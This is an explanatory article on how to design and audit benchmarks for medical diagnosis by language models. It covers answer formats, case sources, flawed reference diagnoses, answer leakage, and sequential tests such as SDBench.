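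Other versions of the experiment usually show a drop too, but its size varies widely. *It is Too Many Options* (2025) paired multiple-choice medical questions with free-response versions and found an average drop of 39 percentage points for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B. In *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (2024), DeepSeek-R1 rephrased MedQA questions so they could be answered without options. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B did noticeably worse on the rephrased questions, while DeepSeek-R1 did only slightly worse. The smaller drop may reflect better reasoning, but questions may also be easier for the model that worded them.

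Scores don't always drop when models have to write their answers. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) compared formats on four medical question sets and expected written answers to score worse, but in 7 of 15 cases they scored more than 3 points higher. Most of this improvement probably comes from how the test worked. Qwen2.5 7B scored 13% with options and 43% without, and 13% is so low that the software probably failed to find a valid letter in many of its responses. The written test also included only questions that a language model had judged convertible to that format, and those may have been easier. Still, the result shows that a multiple-choice score can be too low as well as too high for reasons unrelated to medicine.

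Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore keep only the questions that a physician could answer without seeing the options, give the model the same room to reason in both versions, and hand-check a sample of the responses that the software could not read. Reasoning models can give answers that are hard to score even when the question has no options. In tests with *MediQAl*, a set of French medical questions, some models made up their own options while reasoning and then answered with a letter, sometimes without saying what it stood for.

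### Journal and hospital cases

Exam questions are short and mostly familiar, so they may not show how much answer options help on difficult cases. *DiagnosisArena* has 1,113 cases from ten medical journals, covering 28 specialties. Each case has an open version and a four-option version. In the open version, the model lists five diagnoses in order of confidence, and GPT-4o grades them. Only an exact match counts as correct, so a broader category that includes the right disease gets no credit.

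OpenAI's o1 scored 31.1% when it had to write a diagnosis and 61.9% when it could pick from a list. Baichuan-M1, a much weaker medical model, rose from under 10% to 58.3%. The list narrowed the gap between the two models from more than 21 points to less than 4. Without the list, o3 scored 51.1%, QwQ-32B 25.7% and DeepSeek-R1 17.8%.

The way the researchers built the benchmark exaggerates some of these differences. They ran Baichuan-M1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o twice on each candidate case without answer options and discarded every case that any of them solved. Baichuan-M1's open score is therefore low partly because the researchers removed the cases it solved. They took the wrong options mainly from partly correct answers by o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so o1 in particular was likely to choose them. This may have lowered o1's score with options and made the gap between it and Baichuan-M1 look smaller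 than it was.

One published case shows how options can give an answer away. A 78-year-old man has an ulcer on his penis and, nine years earlier, had a raised white-cell count and swollen lymph nodes. The correct diagnosis is Richter's transformation, in which a slow-growing leukaemia turns into an aggressive lymphoma. The three wrong options are:

- chronic lymphocytic leukaemia
- diffuse large B-cell lymphoma
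- a CD5-positive form of the same lymphoma.

The correct option is by far the longest. It includes the penile ulcer and a note in brackets that the leukaemia has turned into the lymphoma, so it combines two of the other options. A test-taker who knew no haematology might well pick it.

The same case shows how the open version can be too harsh. "Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma" describes the cancer now in the ulcer, and is enough for a physician to know roughly what to do next, but it isn't an exact match. When there are options, the model can see from them how specific its answer has to be. A written task should state this in the instructions, for example by asking for the underlying disease and any transformation or complication.

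Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, also report a steep fall from multiple choice to open diagnosis. Their Bones and Joints (B&J) benchmark has 1,245 questions about orthopaedics and sports medicine, some from Chinese professional exams and the rest based on 203 patients from eight hospitals. It covers treatment as well, but these are the parts that matter for diagnosis:

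| Task | Source | Input | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling knowledge | Exams | Text | Five options | GPT-4o 86.8% |
| Interpreting a clinical note | Exams | Text | Five options | GPT-4o 95.0%, MedGPT 96.0% |
| Interpreting a scan | Hospital cases | Image | Five options | 20% to 40% for leading models |
| Diagnosis from the full case | Hospital cases | Text and images | Written | Under 60% for the best models |
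| Diagnosis with a radiology report | Hospital cases | Text | Written | MedGPT 83.3%, DeepSeek-R1 70.0% |

Wang and colleagues treat the fall from over 90% to under 60% as a gap between passing exams and clinical reasoning. But the source of the cases, the type of input and the answer format all change between the second row and the fourth, so the fall can't be attributed to the format. The other rows suggest that images explain much of it. Models did worst at interpreting scans, a multiple-choice task where the lowest scores matched the 20% expected from guessing. When MedGPT, a text-only medical model, got a radiologist's written report instead of the images, its written diagnoses were right 83% of the time, only 13 points below its multiple-choice score on clinical notes. This comparison also mixes exam questions with hospital patients, and a radiology report may nearly state the diagnosis.

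### When a fixed list is the better choice

Software can grade multiple-choice answers at almost no cost, and anyone who repeats the grading will get the same result. Grading written answers is slower and more expensive. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $19 for the written answers from their twelve models, and about $105 for a model judge to grade those and a similar number of outputs from another test. Written answers also vary between runs. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* ran each of its MedQA questions, with the answer options removed, 100 times per prompt and found that the consistency of a model's answers did not correlate with its accuracy.

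A single scoring rule also lets researchers compare very different systems. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 decision models and 15 configurations of text-generating models on all 1,273 MedQA test questions, producing 68,742 scored results including repeat runs. The paper used MedQA because it allowed a controlled comparison, and sensibly did not present it as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

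The best reason to use a fixed list is that some clinical decisions already have a fixed set of options. For example, after reading an electrocardiogram, a physician either calls the catheterization team or doesn't. Asking a model to write a paragraph about that decision would add grading errors without making the test more realistic.

Ren and colleagues argue that exam questions often leave out context a clinician would need, and that scores for open answers can vary with the evaluator. They built MR-Bench partly to address these problems. It uses hospital data and tests clinical decisions whose answers can be checked for accuracy. Even advanced models did far worse on it than on exams, so a test can be hard without open answers.

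The DRAGON benchmark goes furthest in avoiding written answers. In *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP*, Bosma, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) collected 28,824 medical reports from five Dutch care centres and set 28 tasks. Every task involves choosing labels, extracting measurements or marking terms. They left out text generation and warn that word-overlap measures such as ROUGE can miss factual errors. A central platform keeps the correct labels hidden, runs each submitted program and scores it automatically.

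Each type of task has its own measure:

- **Yes or no**, such as whether a report mentions a lung nodule. The measure is the chance that the model gives a report with a nodule a higher score than one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.
- **Ordered grades**, such as how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises an error of three grades more than an error of one.
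- **Measurements**, such as the size of a tumour. The score depends on the relative error, with a tolerance of 4 mm for lesions.

These measures avoid a common problem with plain accuracy. If 95 of 100 patients with chest pain have no pulmonary embolism, a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but misses every embolism. On the first measure it would score 0.5, because it cannot tell patients with an embolism from those without one.

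Automatic scoring can still overstate a model's accuracy. The best model Bosma and colleagues tested averaged 0.819 out of 1 across all tasks. On the three tasks about lesion size it scored between 0.78 and 0.85, which counted as moderate or good on their scale, yet it got within 1 mm of the reported size for only 7% to 18% of lesions. They concluded that the scale needed revising. The labels also depend on human judgement. When a second group of readers relabelled reports, agreement was high on most tasks but poor on the origin of a cancer (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement), though those readers lacked some of the original annotators' training.

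DRAGON's purpose is to turn reports into labelled data for training other medical software. In most of its tasks, a radiologist or pathologist has already interpreted the images or tissue, and the model only has to find their conclusions in the report. A high score is therefore evidence of skill at reading Dutch medical reports rather than at diagnosis.

### Formats in between

The simplest compromise between a four-option question and a written diagnosis is a longer list of options. With 20 options, blind guessing adds at most 5 percentage points to the score, and ruling out a few diseases helps much less than it does with four. The extra options must be believable, because a list of 20 with 16 absurd options works like a list of four. Even a good long list includes the right answer, so it can't test whether the model would have produced that diagnosis without the list.

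Asking for a diagnosis code removes the visible list but keeps the scoring exact. Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases. In the US version, the heart attack in the running example is I21.11, which means ST elevation with a blocked right coronary artery. This is still a classification task, but the model has to produce the right code from tens of thousands without seeing them listed. A model can identify the disease correctly but give the wrong code. I21.19, for an inferior heart attack involving a different artery, would count as an error even though the patient would get much the same emergency treatment. Scoring the first three characters separately helps, because I21 covers heart attacks in general. Alternatively, the model can write the diagnosis in words, and trained coders can convert it to a code.

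A ranked differential is closer to what physicians write. It also raises the model's score by giving it several attempts. In tests by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 58.7% of the time when it picked from options, 49.2% when it wrote one answer and 68.5% when it wrote a list, which had 3.4 entries on average. The researchers take the gain to mean that models can often produce the right answer but don't choose it as their single best. That is plausible, but extra guesses can't lower the score.

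Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k listed. A benchmark should fix k, because without a limit a model can score well by naming everything. MedGemma 4B's lists averaged 95 entries, many of them repeats. Mean reciprocal rank, which Taveekitworachai and colleagues also report, gives 1 point when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when it comes third and nothing when it is missing. This rewards good ordering, but moving reflux from second place to first raises the score as much as doing the same for a dissection. For the chest pain test, a hospital would need to score separately whether the dangerous causes appear at all.

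Any of these formats can also let the model decline to answer, as a physician does when ordering another test before making a diagnosis. Ordinary scoring discourages this because only an answer can earn a mark. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong one loses c marks and a refusal scores 0. If the model is right with probability q, answering scores q − c(1 − q) marks on average, so it should answer only when q is greater than c/(1 + c). With the usual exam penalty of 1/3 on four options, that threshold is 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess. A hospital that wants an answer only when the model is at least 75% sure should deduct 3 marks for each error and state the penalty in the prompt.

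Models may answer even when they are allowed to abstain, and a test must allow abstention to reveal this. *When AI models take the exam* tested five models on final exams from four courses at a Spanish medical school. The exams deducted marks for wrong answers. The models usually did better than the students, but they answered every question. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) tested models on questions with no correct option, where the right response was to abstain, and accuracy fell substantially for all but one model.

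### Matching the format to the claim

Once the hospital has stated its claim, it can choose a format that supports the claim and check for the error that format tends to produce. Many claims need two formats. For example, a chest pain test might use both a yes-or-no question about calling the catheter team and a written differential diagnosis for the same patients.

| Intended claim | Format | Main error | How the error shows |
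|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the medicine in a licensing exam | Four or five options | Elimination and guessing raise the score | The score falls sharply on the same questions without options, even after the guessing correction |
| It makes a yes-or-no decision correctly, such as calling the catheter team | Fixed labels | Always giving the commonest answer scores well | Accuracy is close to the share of the commonest label, and the model misses most of the rarer cases |
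| It extracts findings from reports | Labels and measurements | A good average hides errors that matter to patients | Few measurements fall within the margin a clinician would accept |
| It can name the disease unaided | One written diagnosis | The grader rejects correct answers over wording or detail | Physicians who regrade a sample accept many of the rejected answers |
| It assigns the correct diagnosis code | A code, with no list shown | The model knows the disease but not the code | Many wrong codes share their first three characters with the right one |
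| It considers the dangerous causes | A ranked list of fixed length | Padding the list raises the score | Accuracy keeps rising with a longer limit, while the first choice is no more often right |
| It recognises when it can't tell | Any format that allows refusal, with a penalty for errors | The model answers regardless | It answers just as many questions when the penalty goes up |

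## Choosing cases and settling the correct diagnosis

Once the hospital has its tasks and answer formats, it needs cases and a reference diagnosis (the answer the benchmark counts as correct) for each one. Unsuitable cases produce a score that applies to the wrong patients, and an incorrect reference diagnosis causes the benchmark to mark a good answer as an error.

### What each source of cases can represent

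Besides exam questions, CPCs, case reports and hospital records, a builder can use synthetic patients, which are cases that a person or a language model invents or alters for the test. The table compares all five sources.

| Source | Who selects the cases | What the text already interprets | What is often missing | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam vignettes | Examiners, to test required knowledge | Which findings matter | Irrelevant findings and false leads | Textbook presentations that every physician should know |
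| CPCs | Physicians and editors, to teach | The order of events and the useful normal findings | Ordinary illness | Difficult cases at a teaching hospital |
| Journal case reports | The treating physicians, then editors | The whole story, which the authors tell knowing how it ends | Routine cases and cases nobody solved | Rare diseases and unusual presentations |
| Hospital records | Patients who come to that hospital, then the builder's filters | Scans, test results and each clinician's impressions | Whatever nobody asked or wrote down, and care elsewhere | Patients at similar hospitals |
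| Synthetic patients | The builder or a language model | Everything, because the writer usually starts from the diagnosis | Details the writer didn't think of | The effect of a controlled change to a case |

CPCs and journal case reports tend to describe unusual illnesses, which some benchmark builders want. Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues built CUPCase from 3,562 reports in BMC journals because they thought exam questions and cases from the medical literature were too much like textbook cases. Their collection covers rare diseases, uncommon presentations and unexpected responses to treatment. But it also comes from the literature, and physicians who write up a case after solving it have little reason to mention findings that turned out to be irrelevant.

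Some benchmark builders turn the case text into codes, which adds another layer of interpretation. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) uses 5,213 published case reports with findings coded in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms. Such coding might reduce an hour of heavy pain spreading to the left arm to little more than "chest pain".

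In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their model, RaDaR, on records from three Chinese hospitals, provided either in full or as codes alone. With codes alone, the share of cases with the right disease among RaDaR's first five suggestions fell from 67% to 35% at one hospital, from 73% to 29% at another and from 84% to 56% at the third. The researchers traced part of the drop to inaccurate coding and lost detail. RaDaR's training on free text probably contributed too.

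Hospital records keep more of the untidy detail of real cases, but they cover only the patients who reached that hospital. Chen's team also followed 113 patients with rare diseases at two of these centres. About 96% had already consulted other institutions, and on average 46 months passed between the first symptom and the first recorded suspicion of the right disease. Records like these may include years of other clinicians' conclusions, which a family doctor seeing the patient for the first time would not have.

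Synthetic cases are most useful when a builder wants to change one thing at a time. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses eight versions of each of 90 existing test items. One version is unchanged, and the others withhold evidence, insert a contradiction, delay some results, or combine these changes. The 720 versions can show which kind of disruption hurts a model's performance, but they cover no more diseases than the original 90 items.

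Changing a finding can also change the correct answer. If a benchmark builder gives the man with chest pain very different blood pressures in his two arms, an aortic dissection becomes much more likely, and "heart attack" may no longer be a fair reference diagnosis. A physician has to confirm the reference for every altered version.

### Rare diseases and common presentations

A benchmark's case mix is its proportions of common, rare, mild and severe conditions, and of healthy people. Changing the mix can change a score as much as using a better model would. A model that recognises 90% of heart attacks and 40% of dissections scores 65% on a set with equal numbers of each, and 87.5% on a set with 19 heart attacks for every dissection.

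Two recent collections, RareArena and ASCENT, differ in where their cases come from and how they divide the information. Chen's RareArena dataset contains rare-disease cases that an automated pipeline collected from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles. Its screening task gives the model only the information available before the confirmatory tests, and its confirmation task provides complete information. For *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with 1,338 MedQA questions and removed those that tested factual recall, statistics or image reading, which left 1,238. They divided each case into steps that follow a hospital record, such as the history, the examination and the laboratory results. At each step, the model lists possible diagnoses.

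| | RareArena | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Rare diseases | Common presentations, as examiners choose them |
| Size | Screening: 49,760 cases, 4,597 diseases. Confirmation: 22,901 cases, 3,522 diseases | 3,078 steps, with 305 kept for testing |
| Reference | The diagnosis in the article | Suspected conditions that clinicians wrote or revised at each step |
| Results | GPT-4o's first choice was right in 33.1% of screening and 64.2% of confirmation cases | F1 of 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.65 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.53 for GPT-5.2 |

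An F1 score reflects both wrong and missed suggestions, so it can't be compared with RareArena's percentages. The table therefore doesn't show whether common presentations are easier to diagnose.

o3-mini ranks above GPT-5.2 on ASCENT, which is surprising because GPT-5.2 is much newer. Choi and colleagues conclude that stepwise diagnosis benefits more from specialised reasoning training than from general ability, but they ran GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode too. The scoring may have affected the ranking. A model that answers "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" when the reference is "respiratory disorder" earns nothing, because its answer counts as too specific. The team also capped each reasoning model's output at 4,096 tokens, which could affect some models more than others. They have not yet measured how physicians score, so we don't know how 0.72 compares with a competent clinician's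 result.

Examiners also choose how often common conditions appear in exam questions, and these proportions differ from those in a clinic. Neither collection can show how often a model would correctly diagnose patients as they arrive at a clinic. Collections of this kind also include few healthy people, which makes it hard to measure how often a model diagnoses disease in people who have none.

Sampling changes the case mix even within one collection. When Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on RareArena, they took at most three cases of each disease so that frequently reported diseases would not dominate. RaDaR's first five suggestions included the right disease in 42.5% of the sampled screening cases, compared with 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o scored 56.9% on the full screening set, but that set has a different mix of cases, so the higher score is not evidence that GPT-4o is better at diagnosis.

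### How the reference diagnosis can be wrong

For some diseases, the best reference comes from pathology, the examination of tissue or other samples from the patient. A pathology result can still be wrong, because a biopsy needle can miss a tumour and two pathologists can disagree about the same slide. Requiring pathology also excludes from the benchmark every patient whose physicians saw no need for a biopsy. Many conditions need other evidence. For the man with chest pain, the best reference is the image of his blocked artery.

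An expert panel can settle cases that have no decisive test, but its members usually read the same incomplete record, and one confident specialist can sway the others. They should therefore write down their diagnoses separately before discussing them.

The reference can also be the opinion of the clinicians who treated the patient. *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) tested models on 160 inpatients at a Chinese hospital and scored each diagnosis by how well it agreed with the specialist's. A model would therefore lose marks for noticing something the specialist had missed.

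Discharge codes are easy to obtain in large numbers, but hospitals assign them largely for billing. Under US coding rules, hospitals must code an inpatient's diagnosis as established even if the physician still called it "probable" at discharge. A benchmark that uses the codes alone therefore can't distinguish a proven heart attack from a suspected one.

For a published case, benchmark builders often accept the article's own conclusion. *CPC-Bench* takes the last section containing the word "diagnosis" from each article. *RareLens* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to check whether each case contained evidence for the reported diagnosis and whether it was plausible according to established knowledge and guidelines. The evidence check addresses the right problem, but the plausibility check could reject a true case because it is surprising, which is often why a journal published it.

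Buckley and colleagues show why confirmed and suspected diagnoses need separate scores. They gave CaBot referral letters for 72 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose illness remains unexplained after extensive testing. The network had diagnosed 26 of these patients. For the other 46, it had read their records and suggested a diagnosis without confirming it. CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 50% of the first group and 72% of the second, a difference hidden by the combined figure of 64%. The groups are small and may differ in difficulty, but it is easier to agree with someone else's reading of the records than to identify the correct disease.

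Some of those patients had more than one diagnosis, which is also common in ordinary care. If an aortic dissection has caused a heart attack and the reference lists only "heart attack", a model that answers "aortic dissection" is marked wrong even though it found the more urgent problem. The reference should list every active diagnosis and identify which ones explain the complaint that brought the patient in. The question should specify whether the model must name the underlying cause, the immediate problem or both.

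### What a 5% error rate does to the ranking

If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 reference diagnoses are wrong, a perfect diagnostician scores 95%, because each correct answer to a mislabelled case counts as an error.

A weaker model can score higher than a diagnostician who makes no mistakes. Suppose the model gets 930 of the 950 correctly labelled cases right. In the 50 mislabelled cases, it gives the true diagnosis 20 times and the benchmark's incorrect label 30 times. It has diagnosed 950 patients correctly but earns 930 + 30 = 960 marks, or 96%. The perfect diagnostician scores only 95%, because the benchmark marks their correct answers to the 50 mislabelled cases as wrong.

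This can happen when the model and whoever set the references make the same errors, for example because a similar model drafted the references. Even without shared errors, a one-point gap between two models on this benchmark is only 10 cases, while 50 references are wrong. Near the ceiling, a higher score may reflect better agreement with wrong references rather than better diagnosis.

Physicians can find many of the errors by rereading cases that several strong models missed, such as the 107 questions that all twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models got wrong. They should also reread a random sample of the cases the models got right, because otherwise they will miss the errors that raised scores.

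### Answers that leak into the case

Even a correct reference diagnosis is useless if the model can read it in the input. For the man with chest pain, the input could reveal the answer through a title such as "Inferior heart attack in a smoker", a line saying he went for catheter treatment, or a later note about his recovery.

In the undiagnosed patients' letters, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 8 of the 26 (31%) that did not mention the diagnosis and, by subtraction, in 38 of the 46 (83%) that did. Some of that gap may exist because a disease is easier to recognise if a referring clinician has already thought of it. Even so, the overall figure of 64% is a poor estimate of how often CaBot can name the diagnosis when the letter does not mention it.

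Whether a test result is a leak depends on the claim. The hospital's claim covers the history, the examination and the first test results, so the electrocardiogram belongs in the input and the picture of the blocked artery does not. RareArena likewise leaves confirmatory tests out of one of its two tasks and includes them in the other.

The choice of a test can also hint at the diagnosis, even if its result is missing. Choi and colleagues note that the later tests in exam cases often reflect what the physicians already suspected.

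ASCENT also leaks answers more directly. At each step after the first, the model receives the reference list of suspected conditions from the earlier steps. When new findings are not decisive, the annotators keep the old list, so the correct answer is already in the prompt. When o3-mini received its own earlier answers instead, its F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.10. Losing the reference lists can't explain the whole fall, because o3-mini's score also dropped by 0.52 at the first step, which by the paper's definition has no earlier list. Something else about the two tests probably differed.

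Builders can prevent such leaks in several ways. *DiagnosisArena* used section headings to identify and remove treatment and follow-up details, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract the history, examination and test results from the remaining text. *MRareBench*, a set of rare-disease cases with images, leaves the written imaging findings out of the question so that a model has to use the images. Builders can check whether this works by running the questions without the images.

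The simplest way to hide the diagnosis in a hospital record is to end the text just before the diagnosis is first mentioned. Searching for the disease's name is not enough to find that point, because an abbreviation, a gene, or a drug that physicians give for only one condition may appear earlier. A physician should read a sample of the shortened cases and mark any sentence that gives the answer away.

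### Cases and labels made by language models

Language models now do much of this sorting and writing, because few builders can pay physicians to prepare thousands of cases. In the *RareLens* project, DeepSeek-V3 applied the inclusion criteria, and 157,525 cases passed. The researchers developed its instructions on a random sample of 500 cases. Physicians have to read a fresh sample of both the accepted and the rejected cases to measure how often the finished screen is wrong, because the first sample was used to improve the instructions.

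Audits of benchmarks have found very different error rates.

| Benchmark | What the reviewers checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| CPC-Bench | 50 multiple-choice questions written by a model | 1 invalid question |
| ASCENT | All 558 cases drafted by DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% needed no edits and 17.5% needed major ones |
| MedCalc-Bench | 1,047 reference answers made with the help of GPT-4 | At least 27% probably wrong or impossible to calculate |
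| ClinicalBench | Reference answers in 241 records of questions about hospital admissions | 44% fully correct, 29.5% wrong and 19.5% in need of revision |

The CPC-Bench result is reassuring but imprecise, because one invalid question in a random sample of 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. RareArena also had two physicians check its cases for leakage, complexity and fidelity to the original report, and they judged its quality to be high.

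A board-certified physician and a medical student reviewed every ASCENT draft and judged that 57.1% needed no edits. Those drafts may have been good, or the reviewers may have accepted plausible text they would not have written themselves. The team has not published a full analysis of how well its reviewers agree. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, drafted another 680 cases, and 97.7% of those drafts needed major edits, so draft quality depends heavily on the model.

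Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, reduced this risk by hiding MedCalc-Bench's original answers from the model and the physicians who rechecked them. MedCalc-Bench tests the calculation of medical risk scores rather than diagnosis, but its reference answers can go wrong in the same way, for example when a model misreads a patient's record. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each answer five times, and the team kept a new answer only if at least four runs agreed. Three physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases without seeing the original or new answers. Their answers matched 20% of the original answers and 74% of the new ones.

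Those two percentages apply only to the worst disagreements. Five runs of one model can also agree on a wrong answer, since the physicians rejected about a quarter of the new labels. Across the whole test set, Ye and colleagues found that leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original labels than against the new ones. Part of that difference could come from models sharing Gemini's mistakes, but it is far larger than the usual gaps between leading models.

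In the *ClinicalBench* (2026) audit, one emergency physician reviewed 241 records. They covered only about 120 questions, most of which appeared twice, once for each of two systems. The error rate is therefore less certain than the number of records would suggest. Faulty reference answers caused 63% of the automatic grader's wrong rejections, and a better grader would not have prevented those.

Discarding doubtful cases improves the reference diagnoses but changes the case mix. *DiagnosisArena* began with 4,175 case reports and kept 1,783 after removing easy or poorly supported cases. The last stage reduced these to 1,113 by removing cases that physicians found ambiguous and cases in which eight attempts by DeepSeek-R1 did not reach a consensus on a diagnosis related to the reference. The DeepSeek-R1 filter catches faulty cases, but it also removes sound ones that the model found too hard.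 The remaining cases are hard for some models and manageable for DeepSeek-R1, so they are useful for testing models but do not correspond to any group of patients.

### A checklist for a case set

The hospital can check its chest pain cases against six points. The same points work for judging a published benchmark.

1. **Inclusion rule.** Define who qualifies before running any model, for example every adult whose main complaint on arrival was chest pain. Record how many cases each filter removed and why.

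2. **Dates.** Take consecutive patients between two stated dates, so that nobody can pick the memorable ones. For published cases, record the publication date as well, because older cases are more likely to be in a model's training data.

3. **Case mix.** Count the patients with each diagnosis, how severe their conditions were, and how many had nothing serious. If the hospital adds extra dissections to get enough of them, it should report their results separately and give the original proportions.

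4. **Source of truth.** State the evidence behind each reference, such as a scan, a panel's decision or a discharge code, and whether the diagnosis is confirmed or only probable. List any other active diagnoses.

5. **Second reader.** Have another physician diagnose each case from the full record without seeing the reference or any model's answer. Publish how often the two agreed before they discussed their differences, and set aside the cases they could not settle.

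6. **Leakage screen.** Remove titles, later notes and treatments that reveal the answer, then search for synonyms, abbreviations and telltale drugs. Have a physician read a sample of the finished inputs, and compare the model's accuracy on cases with and without any remaining mention of the diagnosis.

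## Deciding what the model sees: the whole case at once or findings on request

The hospital now has chest pain cases with reference diagnoses and has to decide how much of each case the model sees at the start. In static evaluation, the model receives the whole case at once, while in sequential evaluation it receives a short opening and has to request the rest. DR.BENCH, DiagnosisArena and most of the tasks in CPC-Bench are static.

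### What a static case leaves out

In a static case, a clinician has already chosen the questions and tests and decided when there was enough evidence to act, so the model makes none of these choices.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that static cases can therefore make models look more competent than they are. They say such cases can hide three faults: settling on a diagnosis too early, clinging to a first idea, and ordering tests indiscriminately. A static case can't show indiscriminate testing at all, because the model orders no tests.

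Some researchers compromise by releasing the findings in stages, as CPC-Bench does in its touchpoints task. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, describes a study that gave 21 models the findings of 29 published cases step by step, starting with age, gender and symptoms. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but every one failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential. Staged release can reveal weak reasoning from incomplete information, but the researchers still choose which findings come next, so a model may receive a decisive finding it would never have asked for.

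Recent results suggest that naming the disease and investigating it properly are separate skills. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 tasks and checked whether each one reached the right diagnosis, asked the essential questions and used the required tools. Claude Opus 5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks but met every criterion in 29.4%. GPT-6 Astra got 87.4% of the diagnoses right and covered 88.0% of the essential questions, but completed the required tool use in 39.3% of tasks. GPT-5.3-codex had the widest gap between correct diagnoses (84.4%) and fully passed tasks (3.6%).

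A score that requires every part to be right is bound to be lower than the score for any one part. A model that skips a required step may also have been efficient rather than careless. It can safely skip a second blood test if the first was conclusive, but it can't safely skip the check for a dissection. To judge this, someone has to look at which steps the model skipped, and a static test doesn't record them.

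### How SDBench works

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) is the best-known attempt to test the whole diagnostic process. Nori's team at Microsoft released it as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Science* in October 2026. The preprint uses 304 consecutive CPCs published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a hormonally active tumour. Each case runs as follows.

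1. **Opening.** The model reads two or three sentences. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has fever and respiratory failure, cloudy areas on his lung images and a hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%.

2. **Action.** The model chooses one of three actions: asking about the history or examination, ordering tests, or giving a final diagnosis. It has to name each test. It can order a "CBC", or complete blood count, but not "blood work".

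3. **Reply.** A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full article, including the diagnosis, and returns only the findings requested. Under rules that physicians devised, it must not interpret results or give hints. It withholds images until the model orders them, and reveals a finding that proves a particular disease only if the model orders the exact test for it.

4. **Repetition.** The model continues asking and testing for as long as it likes. It can give only one final diagnosis, which ends the case.

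5. **Scoring.** A model judge compares the diagnosis with the published one, and a separate program adds up the cost of the investigation.

If the chest pain case were in SDBench, the opening might give only the man's age and complaint. The model would have to request his blood pressure in both arms to find out that the readings were the same, so the opening would no longer reveal that someone had considered a dissection.

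### Why the Gatekeeper invents findings

A published case contains only the results its authors chose to report. In pilot studies, physicians and models often asked for other results, and the Gatekeeper at first answered "Not Available". Nori and colleagues found that this answer was a hint. A published case mostly describes tests that helped its physicians reach the diagnosis, so a missing result suggests that the model is on the wrong track. The answer also penalises a model that is following a reasonable line of investigation the original physicians didn't pursue.

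They therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. According to *SDBench*, the project page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the current version still does this.

A panel of physicians checked 508 of the replies, some real and some invented, for leaked clues, findings the model hadn't ordered, interpretations, and decisive results given too early. They flagged eight as potential problems but, after discussion, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

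This is a good result for a single reply, but the physicians who took the benchmark made about 14 requests per case. If 8 in 508 replies are questionable and spread evenly, about one case in five contains at least one. The random sample of 508 replies contained no leaks, but the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per reply, which would mean a leak in roughly 8% of cases with 14 replies each. The true rate may well be far lower.

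The review was mainly a search for hints, so it doesn't show whether the invented results are realistic. Suppose a model orders a D-dimer test for the man with chest pain. This blood test helps rule out clots, but it is often raised in people without them. If the article doesn't mention the test, the Gatekeeper, which has been given the diagnosis of heart attack, might invent a normal result. The model would then drop pulmonary embolism from its list, although a real result might have been raised and led the physician to order a scan.

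If invented test results fit the reference diagnosis too neatly, extra tests would be more useful in the benchmark than in a hospital. Nori's team found that models that spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, and they take this as evidence that gathering information matters. That is surely right, but overly neat results could account for part of the pattern.

Nobody can check an invented D-dimer result against the patient, because nobody did the test, but a benchmark designer can measure how much invented results affect scores. The software can log which replies are invented, so the designer can compare accuracy on cases with many invented replies and cases with few. The designer can also rerun some cases with a different Gatekeeper model. If the ranking of the tested models changes, the ranking depends partly on what the Gatekeeper invented.

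### What SDBench counts as cost

If tests cost nothing, a model could order every available test before making a diagnosis. SDBench charges $300 for each physician visit, which covers any number of consecutive questions and ends when the model orders a test. A language model converts each ordered test into a billing code, and the program looks up its price in a large US health system's 2023 price list. This worked for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimated the price of the rest.

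The visit rule fits a clinic better than an emergency department. If a model asks the man with chest pain five questions, orders an electrocardiogram and then asks two more, it pays for two visits. In an emergency department, the same physician would walk back to the bed. A model can save $300 by asking all its questions first, but this delays the most urgent test.

Nori's team also uses money as a substitute for discomfort, risk and delay, which it acknowledges is imperfect. Counting questions instead causes a similar problem. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language software for emergency departments, points out that rewarding short conversations produces models that ask as little as possible, when the real limit is the clinician's time. For chest pain, the hospital could record the time to the first electrocardiogram alongside the cost.

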